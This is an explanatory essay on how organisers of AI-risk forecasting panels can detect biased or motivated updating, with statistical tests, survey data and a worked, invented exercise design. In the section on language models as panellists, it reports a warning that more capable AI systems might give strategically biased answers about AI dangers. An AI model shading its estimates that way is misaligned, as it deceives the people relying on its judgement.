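Wishful thinking shifts a forecaster's average later estimate away from their current one. The forecaster in the Bayes' rule example would go from 10% to 25% after an alarming result and to about 5% after a reassuring one. Their numbers imply a 24% chance of an alarming result, so the two later estimates, weighted by probability, average to 10%. A forecaster who gives alarming results half weight would rise to only 16% after one, so such a test would lower their estimate to 7.9% on average, a drop of about two percentage points.

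An organiser who has recorded what each person hopes for can check whether that person's estimates drift towards it. But someone who is honestly wrong about how fast AI will improve will also keep revising in one direction, because the increases and decreases in their estimates cancel out only if their expectations about the evidence were right.

A related test checks whether the old estimate predicts the revision. *Martingale Score* (2025), which applies the test to language models, fits the equation

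revision = a + b × old estimate

and checks whether b is zero. If forecasters who start at 10% fall to 7% on average, while those who start at 60% rise to 66%, b is 9/50, or 0.18. A positive b means that people are becoming more entrenched, and a negative b suggests that they overreact. The slope misses a drift that affects everyone equally, which appears in a instead.

### Movement and uncertainty

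Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether people change their minds too much or too little. They measure movement by squaring each change in an estimate and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule,

expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

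If an estimate goes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − q). The average value of q is p, so this difference is zero on average.

One of their examples is the chance that two coin tosses will both be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

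Suppose a forecaster's successive estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are 10%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. Each of the four changes adds 0.1², or 0.01, so the total movement is 0.04. Uncertainty starts and ends at 0.09, so the reduction in uncertainty is zero.

This path alone doesn't prove overreaction, because the equation holds only on average. A perfect Bayesian could receive evidence that moves them from 10% to 20% half the time (and to zero otherwise), and from 20% back to 10% eight times out of nine (and to 100% otherwise). They would then follow this path about 20% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a forecast starting at 10%, a single path would need a movement above 1.64 to be suspicious at the 5% level. That would take more than 160 swings of this size.

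The practical version pools revisions from many people and questions:

Z = √n × (average movement − average reduction) ÷ standard deviation of the differences

where n is the number of revisions. A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin require a total movement of at least 3, however many revisions there are. This makes the test almost useless for very small risks. A change from 0.3% to 0.2% contributes one millionth, so an organiser would need three million of them. A change from 40% to 60% contributes 0.04, and 75 of those would be enough. The test therefore suits cruxes with intermediate probabilities far better than extinction itself.

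Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a stable habit.

Careless reporting can produce the same result. Random error with a standard deviation of s in each answer adds 2s² to the expected movement at every revision. A standard deviation of seven percentage points would account for all the movement in the 10%, 20%, 10% path. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), noisy reports can make a rational agent appear to overreact on both this test and the regression. Organisers can estimate the noise by repeating some questions when there has been no news.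 To explain the result in Augenblick and Rabin's data, the error would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, which they consider implausible.

Even without noise, the test detects some errors better than others. The table shows how often it detected four errors in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, in which each path began at 50% and contained up to 100 pieces of evidence. The weights apply to log odds, and a weight of 100% is correct.

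| Error | 10 paths | 30 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence gets 85% weight | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| New evidence gets 120% weight | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Old estimate gets 95% weight | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Old estimate gets 120% weight | 38% | 76% | 100% |

Motivated updating is not among these errors, and the test handles it poorly. The hopeful forecaster at 10% drifts away from 50%, which the test records as too little movement. Someone with the same hope who starts at 90% drifts towards 50%, which it records as too much. A panel containing both could pass. A forecaster who never reads safety research would also pass, because their estimates are those of a rational person with less information. For beliefs that drift towards a known answer, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a variant that averages

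(old estimate − hoped-for answer) × (old estimate − new estimate)

One check is to measure how far each person's estimate moves towards the answer they hope for, which is zero risk for someone who hopes that AI is safe. These movements should average zero for a Bayesian, and a positive average means that estimates are drifting towards the hoped-for answer. This check again requires a record of what people hoped for.

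### Repeated forecasts about AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that provide some of the data these tests need. The surveys cover experts, superforecasters and the general public, with the experts chosen partly because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The panel is due to run for three years, so the organisers will have time to repeat questions and follow individuals.

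In its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel repeated a question for the first time. The question, first put to panellists in mid-2025, asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists gave a probability for each level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these average expected levels for people who answered both times:

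| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages don't show how much participants differed in the direction of their revisions. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people made large upward revisions and about 29 made large downward ones. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

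The rise in the averages isn't evidence of bias either. All the panellists saw the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to 264 independent ones. The scale also measures importance, not harm. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so many of those who revised upward may have been accepting welcome news.

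Organisers can't apply Augenblick and Rabin's main test to an average level, because they also need to know how uncertain each person was. But the panel collects a probability for every level, so the institute could use a version of the test that adds up movement and uncertainty across all levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Repeating that question would show more directly how estimates of AI risk change.

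The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts more often. One of its milestones is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In mid-2026, the group reported that its expected dates had moved slightly earlier and that events were progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

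The size of the revision is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The group used to base this forecast on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. It now combines these with estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers and with the revenue of the leading AI company. It also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, which some of its forecasters had not assumed before. A change in the date could reflect new evidence, a new method or a different question. An organiser could separate these by running the old method on the new data and publishing both answers.

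The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the model's results while choosing inputs, although one of them saw the output of a simplified version before setting some of his. Like an update rule, this precaution makes people judge the evidence before they know how it will change their estimate.

### Errors in one direction

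Forecasters who consistently underestimate AI progress are updating too slowly, but you can't tell why from their errors alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's late-2025 forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

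The panel made a similar forecast in the spring of 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. During the survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. People who repeatedly err in the same direction could have improved their forecasts by revising more after the earlier errors. They may have revised too little because they wanted AI to progress more slowly, but they may instead have been conservative about all evidence, trusted long-run averages, or expected a technical obstacle that never appeared.

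Panellists who underestimate AI progress may do so because they are conservative forecasters or because they hope for slow progress. Organisers can separate these explanations by comparing panellists with different hopes. If those who would profit from rapid progress underestimate it as much as those who fear it, wishes probably aren't the cause. Organisers also need to look at questions where progress was slower than expected, because only there should the two kinds of forecaster respond differently.

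### Comparison groups

Comparing people's estimates from before and after they see evidence doesn't establish that the evidence changed their minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

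About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
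|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the topic before. People who already know an argument shouldn't revise much when they hear it again, so the experts' small revisions don't necessarily show stubbornness. The experts' average fell because of two people. Attendees rated their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have affected how much they thought they had known.

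Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk, and that attendees were not typical of the public. Without a comparison group, Kestin and Soares can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of this pressure or of answering the same question twice. The upward shift also isn't proof that the audience updated irrationally, since everyone heard the same talk and all of them could have been right to revise upward if it was more persuasive than they expected.

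The format of the evidence also matters. The research group AI Impacts asked people for their probabilities before and after showing them arguments that AI is dangerous. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In a larger round without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The argument from expert opinion raised estimates even less than a control argument did. An organiser who tested only the argument from expert opinion, with no control, could easily have mistaken ordinary fluctuation for its effect.

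**Randomised arms** provide the clearest comparison. The organiser randomly picks half the panel to see a laboratory's result today. The other half sees it a week later, and everyone gives a new estimate just before then. Other news affects both halves equally, so any systematic difference between their estimates comes from the result. With one alarming and one reassuring report, the organiser could instead randomise the order in which panellists read them. Bayes' rule leads to the same final estimate in either order, so a difference would indicate that people's first impressions had changed how they read the second report. The design fails if panellists talk to each other or read the result in the news.

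**Parallel panels** receive the same evidence but have no contact with each other, which helps to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of discussion. In the Cybench pilot, discussion moved the two groups in different directions. If only one of several panels plays down an alarming result, the cause may be an influential member or a persuasive argument.

A group with no stake can provide the neutral comparison that the definition of motivated updating requires. For example, statisticians from outside AI could read the same results and give their own likelihood ratios. However, they may know less about AI, so a difference between their ratios and the experts' could reflect expertise. Asking the outsiders only which of the outcomes recorded in the forecasters' update rules had occurred would require less expertise. The organiser could first remove the forecasters' names and estimates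 from the rules.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Shrinking disagreement does not by itself show that an exercise has worked. The gap between experts and superforecasters on Silver's scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months, but both groups could still be wrong about 2040. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. This is somewhat reassuring, but he had chosen the inputs for all three himself.

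Suppose half a panel gives a near-term event a 10% chance, the other half gives it 50%, and after discussion everyone says 30%. The members' average Brier score will improve slightly whether or not the event happens. But the panel's average forecast was 30% all along, so anyone relying on it has learned nothing from the change. If everyone had instead followed a confident speaker to 10%, the Brier penalty for the panel's average forecast would rise from 0.49 to 0.81 if the event happened. Organisers should therefore score the panel's average forecasts from both before and after the discussion.

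### What a panel of 22 can detect

The 2023 project had 22 participants, and exercises of that size can detect only large biases. Suppose each person promises to update by 0.81 in log odds on one alarming result and by the same amount on one reassuring result, with the day-to-day noise assumed earlier. Noise alone would make the difference between the shares of the two updates that a person makes vary with a standard deviation of about 74 percentage points. A panel of 22 would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 46 points. The organiser could therefore expect to detect the bias only if the typical member was nearly as biased as the forecaster who made 47% of one update and 100% of the other, a difference of 53 points.

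Detecting an average difference of 20 points would take about 110 people, or 22 people responding to about five results in each direction. Adding results is usually better than adding people, because more people don't help if everyone misreads the same result in the same way.

Splitting the panel makes the problem worse. With 11 people in each randomised arm, eight people in one arm might lower their estimates and only three in the other. Even this apparently large effect gives a p-value of 0.09 in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

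Discussion reduces the amount of independent information further. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the size of each discussion group and r is the correlation between its members' revisions. For two groups of 11 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 4, so 22 people provide about as much information as five or six working alone. Organisers can avoid some of this loss by collecting private revisions before any discussion.

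A small panel may be biased even if a test finds no significant bias. Its organisers should report the smallest bias the test had a good chance of detecting, so that readers don't mistake a weak test for evidence that the panel is unbiased.

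## A complete exercise, step by step

The exercise, participants and numbers in this section are invented. Participants estimate the probability that, before the end of 2035, AI will cause an event that kills at least a million people within a year. AI counts as the cause if the event would not have happened without an AI system's actions or assistance. The exercise runs for two years and uses eight cruxes that should resolve in that time.

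### Recruiting the panel

The organisers recruit thirty forecasters: ten who put the risk below 1%, ten who put it above 10%, and ten in between. The biases of a mixed group are more likely to offset one another than the biases of people from a single network. The organisers ask candidates the exact question before choosing anyone, because a reputation for being worried or sceptical doesn't reliably predict a person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues chose concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, but the group's first estimates ranged from 4% to 65%.

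If the organisers recruit panellists by viewpoint, the panel's average will depend largely on how many they took from each camp. They should therefore report the groups separately and not present the average as expert opinion.

Each camp nominates candidates and the organisers draw names at random, so no single organisation chooses who speaks for a view. In the 2023 project, the funder's staff partly made that choice. Forecasters declare their employer, shareholdings, funding and published predictions, and say which result they would welcome on each crux. Some good candidates will refuse to disclose their finances, so the organisers ask for broad bands instead of exact amounts.

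Funders have interests to declare too. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a grant for a panel of AI experts and places it within the funder's focus on potential risks from advanced AI. Readers should know about that focus, though it doesn't mean the funder influenced anyone's forecast.

### First estimates and shared cruxes

As in the IDEA protocol, each forecaster makes a first estimate alone, which limits deference to famous colleagues. The organisers ask for the estimate again a week later, before any discussion, to measure how much each person's answers vary from day to day. Repeating the estimate takes each person about an hour.

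Forecasters from opposite camps then pair up to look for cruxes, so that nobody can choose only tests that are unlikely to count against their own view. Rosenberg and colleagues screened about 11 ideas every two weeks with ten-minute forecasts, then asked for about an hour's work on each of the best. They also considered cruxes from experts interviewed for the conditional trees project. Outside suggestions help because two camps that have argued for years may overlook the same question.

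The organisers rank the candidate questions by value of information and value of discrimination. Either camp can reject a question as misleading, but must propose a replacement. This is the slowest step, and it may leave only questions that everyone accepts because nobody finds them very informative.

One of the eight cruxes concerns a randomised trial due in 2027. It resolves positively if novices with a leading AI model complete a set of laboratory tasks at least three times as often as novices with only the internet. Dana, a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.8%, assigns a positive result a likelihood ratio of 2. Lee, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 20%, assigns it a ratio of 3.

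### Writing and freezing the rules

A forecaster can update exactly as promised even if the promised likelihood ratio was wishful. To check for this, the organisers ask people outside both camps, such as statisticians and biosafety specialists with no published view on AI catastrophe, to write their own likelihood ratios for the four of the eight cruxes on which the camps' ratios differ most. The outsiders' median ratio for the laboratory trial is 4. The organisers compare the forecasters' ratios with this one but don't require anyone to adopt it.

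The organisers then publish the rules in a dated register and close it to changes. The register contains the wording of each question, every forecaster's probabilities and ratios, and the procedure for judging results. It also lists the assumptions behind each ratio, such as Lee's assumption that the public will have access to the model in the trial. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking each assumption, the evidence for it and the confidence placed in it, so that people maintaining a risk model can see which assumptions new information has undermined.

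Freezing the rules also preserves honest mistakes. Publishing a rule can be dangerous if it describes how someone might make a biological weapon. For those entries, the organisers publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and give the full text to a trusted body. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured a similar division, with general findings open to all and sensitive details restricted.

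### When a result arrives

In the trial, 24% of the novices with AI complete the tasks, compared with 6% of those without. But the researchers switched off the model's safeguards, and there was nothing about safeguards in the question. This gives sceptics a reason to reject the result and concerned participants a reason to accept it.

Three judges who have made no forecasts decide whether the result is clear, marginal or void. Each camp nominates one, and those two choose the third. The judges see the result and the criteria but not the forecasters' estimates. The forecasters have already recorded a separate ratio for a marginal result. The judges decide that this result is clear, because the question was about what a leading model can do. They publish their reasons, since they may have biases of their own. They also shouldn't work for the organisers, since Jackson and colleagues warn against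 having one organisation both support a risk model and audit it.

The trial's researchers send their findings to the judges in confidence, and the judges rule on them. Every forecaster then gives a fresh estimate of the risk of catastrophe before the organisers disclose the result and the ruling together. Dana's fresh estimate is 0.6% and Lee's is 15%, both lower than when they wrote their rules because other news has reassured them since. Collecting these estimates before disclosure works only if the researchers cooperate and the result doesn't leak. It also takes 120 hours of the panel's time, at half an hour per forecaster for each of eight results.

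The forecasters revise their estimates privately before discussing the result. Anyone who departs from their rule has to write down why. Those who follow their rules also have to write a sentence, since otherwise some might comply just to avoid the work. Dana objects that the novices received more coaching than a real attacker would. The organisers ask whether she would have raised this if the novices had failed, and check whether she had listed coaching among her assumptions.

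A plausible reason is easy to invent, so a single entry in this log proves little. If Dana found faults only in the alarming results across all eight, that would be stronger evidence of motivated updating.

### Publishing two estimates

The organisers publish the estimate that each forecaster's rule required alongside the one the forecaster freely gave.

| | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the result | 0.6% | 15% |
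| Required by own rule | 1.2% | 35% |
| Implied by outsiders' ratio | 2.4% | 41% |
| Freely given | 0.8% | 40% |
| Share of promised update made, in log odds | 42% | 121% |

The gap between the required and free estimates shows how much depends on judgements made after the result was known. Dana revised less than she had promised and Lee revised more, and both differences favour the views they already held. This could be chance. Under the previous section's assumptions about noise and the size of updates, thirty forecasters and four results in each direction would give the organisers a good chance of detecting an average difference of about 20 percentage points between the share of the promised revision that people make after alarming results and the share they make after reassuring ones.

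Publishing two estimates invites people to quote whichever they prefer, so the register should state in advance which is the headline figure. As long as the rule-based figure always appears next to it, the free estimate is the better choice because it can account for things the rules left out.

### Anonymity or accountability

Forecasters who sign their estimates risk their reputation if they break a promise. But a well-known sceptic may find it harder to change position in public, and an AI company may not let its employees speak freely. The 2023 project used aliases. The Forecasting Research Institute's public repository, *adversarial-collab*, contains the participants' conditional forecasts under those aliases and the code for the published analysis. Outsiders can check the calculations, but not whether a given participant had a stake in the answer.

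In the invented exercise, each forecaster keeps one alias throughout, and the register shows their interests in broad categories. An independent auditor knows their names and checks their declarations. The categories are broad because, in a panel of thirty, a description such as "virologist with shares in an AI company" could identify someone. Forecasters who want to use their own names must decide before the first result is known. If they could wait, those who had kept their promises would be the most likely to reveal their names.

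### A few people or many

Paying the thirty forecasters for 60 hours each, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $180,000. Larger panels require much less work from each person. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, and Open Philanthropy granted $1,071,000 over two years towards that work. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers forecasters only $200 for six months of surveys on roughly 15 to 25 research projects, or about $8 to $13 per project, according to *About the Forecasting Panel*.

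A large group gives a better picture of opinion in a field, and its average may be fairly accurate even if most individual answers are poor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) makes this point about its own survey, but reports that question framing substantially affected the answers, and averaging can't correct that effect. Quick answers are also a weak basis for update rules, as the ten-minute forecasts in the 2023 project showed.

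The organisers can combine the two approaches by adding 300 specialists who answer only the main question and the question about the laboratory trial. Half of them, chosen at random, learn the trial's result a week after the others, so the organisers can compare the two halves. The panel of thirty is too small for this comparison. If the 300 respond very differently from the thirty, the panel may be unusual.

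The 300 have no say in choosing the cruxes. Jackson and colleagues note that broad participation can make a process more legitimate, but can also make agreement harder and allow strategic pressure.

### Strict rules and unforeseen evidence

Rules that nobody can reinterpret are useful only while conditions remain similar to those when the rules were written. Jackson and colleagues' participants generally thought that risk models should be updated in response to new evidence, not only on a fixed timetable. Their examples of such evidence include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and the failure of a core assumption.

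In the invented exercise, the judges can cancel a rule if one of its assumptions fails. Suppose the developer withdraws the trial's model from public use before the result arrives. Lee can ask the judges to cancel the ratio of 3, which assumed public access, and then record a new one. The judges have to decide before they see the result, or a forecaster could use the procedure to escape an unwelcome update.

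When an event occurs that no rule covers, the organisers hold a special round of estimates only if at least one member of each camp requests it, or if the judges do. If either camp could call a round alone, it might do so only for news that suited it. The judges can call one too because a camp may refuse to take some evidence seriously. In a special round, the outsiders give a likelihood ratio first, and the forecasters then give theirs without seeing it. The organisers label the resulting estimates as unplanned.

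### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human experts usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, which tests whether language models could do the same work. In their method, one model plays five experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst, and another instance of the same model acts as the organiser, summarising the experts' answers between rounds.

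Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophe directly, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their method on three cybersecurity benchmarks where AI agents' success rates were known. They hid one rate at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the others in a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

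When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations mostly disappeared. The models had evidently used prior information about those systems, as a human expert would. But estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is much easier than judging the chance of an unprecedented disaster. The models were also poor at estimating their uncertainty. The plausible ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

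Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, including the Cybench pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the pilot's Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. Agreement was weaker on more distant or open-ended quantities. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median.

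An organiser who uses simulated experts should count each model as roughly one panellist, however many personas it is given. In a ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially gave answers 2.4 points apart on average, but only 0.5 points apart after they saw the summary. Answers from the same persona on different models were 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 afterwards.

A language model's estimates may lean one way even though it has no career, shares or reputation to protect. Jackson and colleagues point out that such estimates reflect the composition of the training data and the developer's later refinement. If most people who write about AI catastrophe find it alarming, a model's estimates may reflect their view. The developer, who has a stake in the answer, might also have trained the model to sound reassuring. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to judge the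 dangers of AI is circular, and that more capable systems might give strategically biased answers. Policymakers may also trust a model's estimate less than a human expert's, even if it is equally accurate.

An organiser can test models in a way that is impossible with people, by giving one copy of a model an alarming result and another copy a reassuring result of equal strength, with no information passing between them. The organiser can also change the name of the AI company in the report and see whether the estimate changes. Lorenz and Fritz showed how easily such reruns can be done. They added observations made after the original sea-level study, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

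In the invented exercise, the organisers put every question to models from at least three developers and report the models' estimates separately from the human ones. The register records the exact version and instructions for each model, because a new version is in effect a different forecaster. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes how models can also help people work together.

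### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A more basic objection is that forecasters shouldn't reduce their views on AI catastrophe to a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026), Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, not randomness. He imagines someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six faces have a star. If that person puts the chance of rolling a star at one in three, because one of the three visible faces has one, the estimate hides that half the die is unknown.

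Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 100%. **Belief** is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. **Plausibility** is C + I, everything the evidence against it has not ruled out. For the die, Belief in a star is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. The corresponding single probability, C/(C + N), leaves out ignorance.

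Two forecasters who both say 2% may therefore mean different things. One might have C = 0.8%, N = 39.2% and I = 60%, and the other C = 2%, N = 98% and no ignorance. An update rule for such a range assigns the three numbers to each possible result as well. Suppose both forecasters agree that an alarming result would count 5% towards catastrophe and otherwise tell them nothing. Under Yager's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes for combining independent evidence, the new values are

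new C = C + 5% × I

new N = N × 95%

and ignorance makes up the rest. A reassuring result that counts 10% against catastrophe works the same way, with C and N exchanged. The table shows Belief and Plausibility, with the single probability in brackets.

| | 60% ignorance | No ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8% to 60.8% (2%) | 2% to 2% (2%) |
| After alarming result | 3.8% to 62.8% (9.3%) | 2% to 6.9% (2.1%) |
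| After reassuring result | 0.7% to 54.8% (1.6%) | 1.8% to 2% (1.8%) |

The same alarming result multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 5 for the forecaster with 60% ignorance, but by only 1.05 for the one with none. This supports Lohn's view that a single probability leaves out something important. However, a forecaster who records likelihood ratios in advance reveals much of this information, because someone whose 2% is based on very little evidence should expect strong new evidence to change it a lot.

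Ranges also make forecasts harder to score. If no catastrophe happens, a range of 0.8% to 60.8% gets a Brier penalty of almost nothing at one end and 0.37 at the other, and a forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" can never be wrong. Organisers can't fix this just by finding a better formula of the same kind. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that any scoring rule that made honesty the best policy for every possible range would have to give all forecasts the same score, so it would reward nobody for being right.

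Some checks for biased revision also stop working. A forecaster's later probabilities should average out to today's, but Belief can properly rise on average as ignorance shrinks. When someone turns over an unseen face of Lohn's die, Belief in a star rises from 1/6 to 2/6 if the face has a star and stays at 1/6 if it doesn't. A forecaster could also respond to every unwelcome result by claiming more ignorance, and the organiser would have no simple way to show that this broke a promise.

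Combining several people's ranges requires further choices. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. These methods assume the experts have independent evidence. For panellists who have read the same reports, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their individual views. He acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxes and that experts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability.

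Lohn recommends supplementing probabilities by asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In the invented exercise, forecasters answer both questions whenever they give an estimate. The organisers use the probability for scoring and for checking promises, and publish the two answers beside it so readers can see how much of a 2% estimate rests on evidence.
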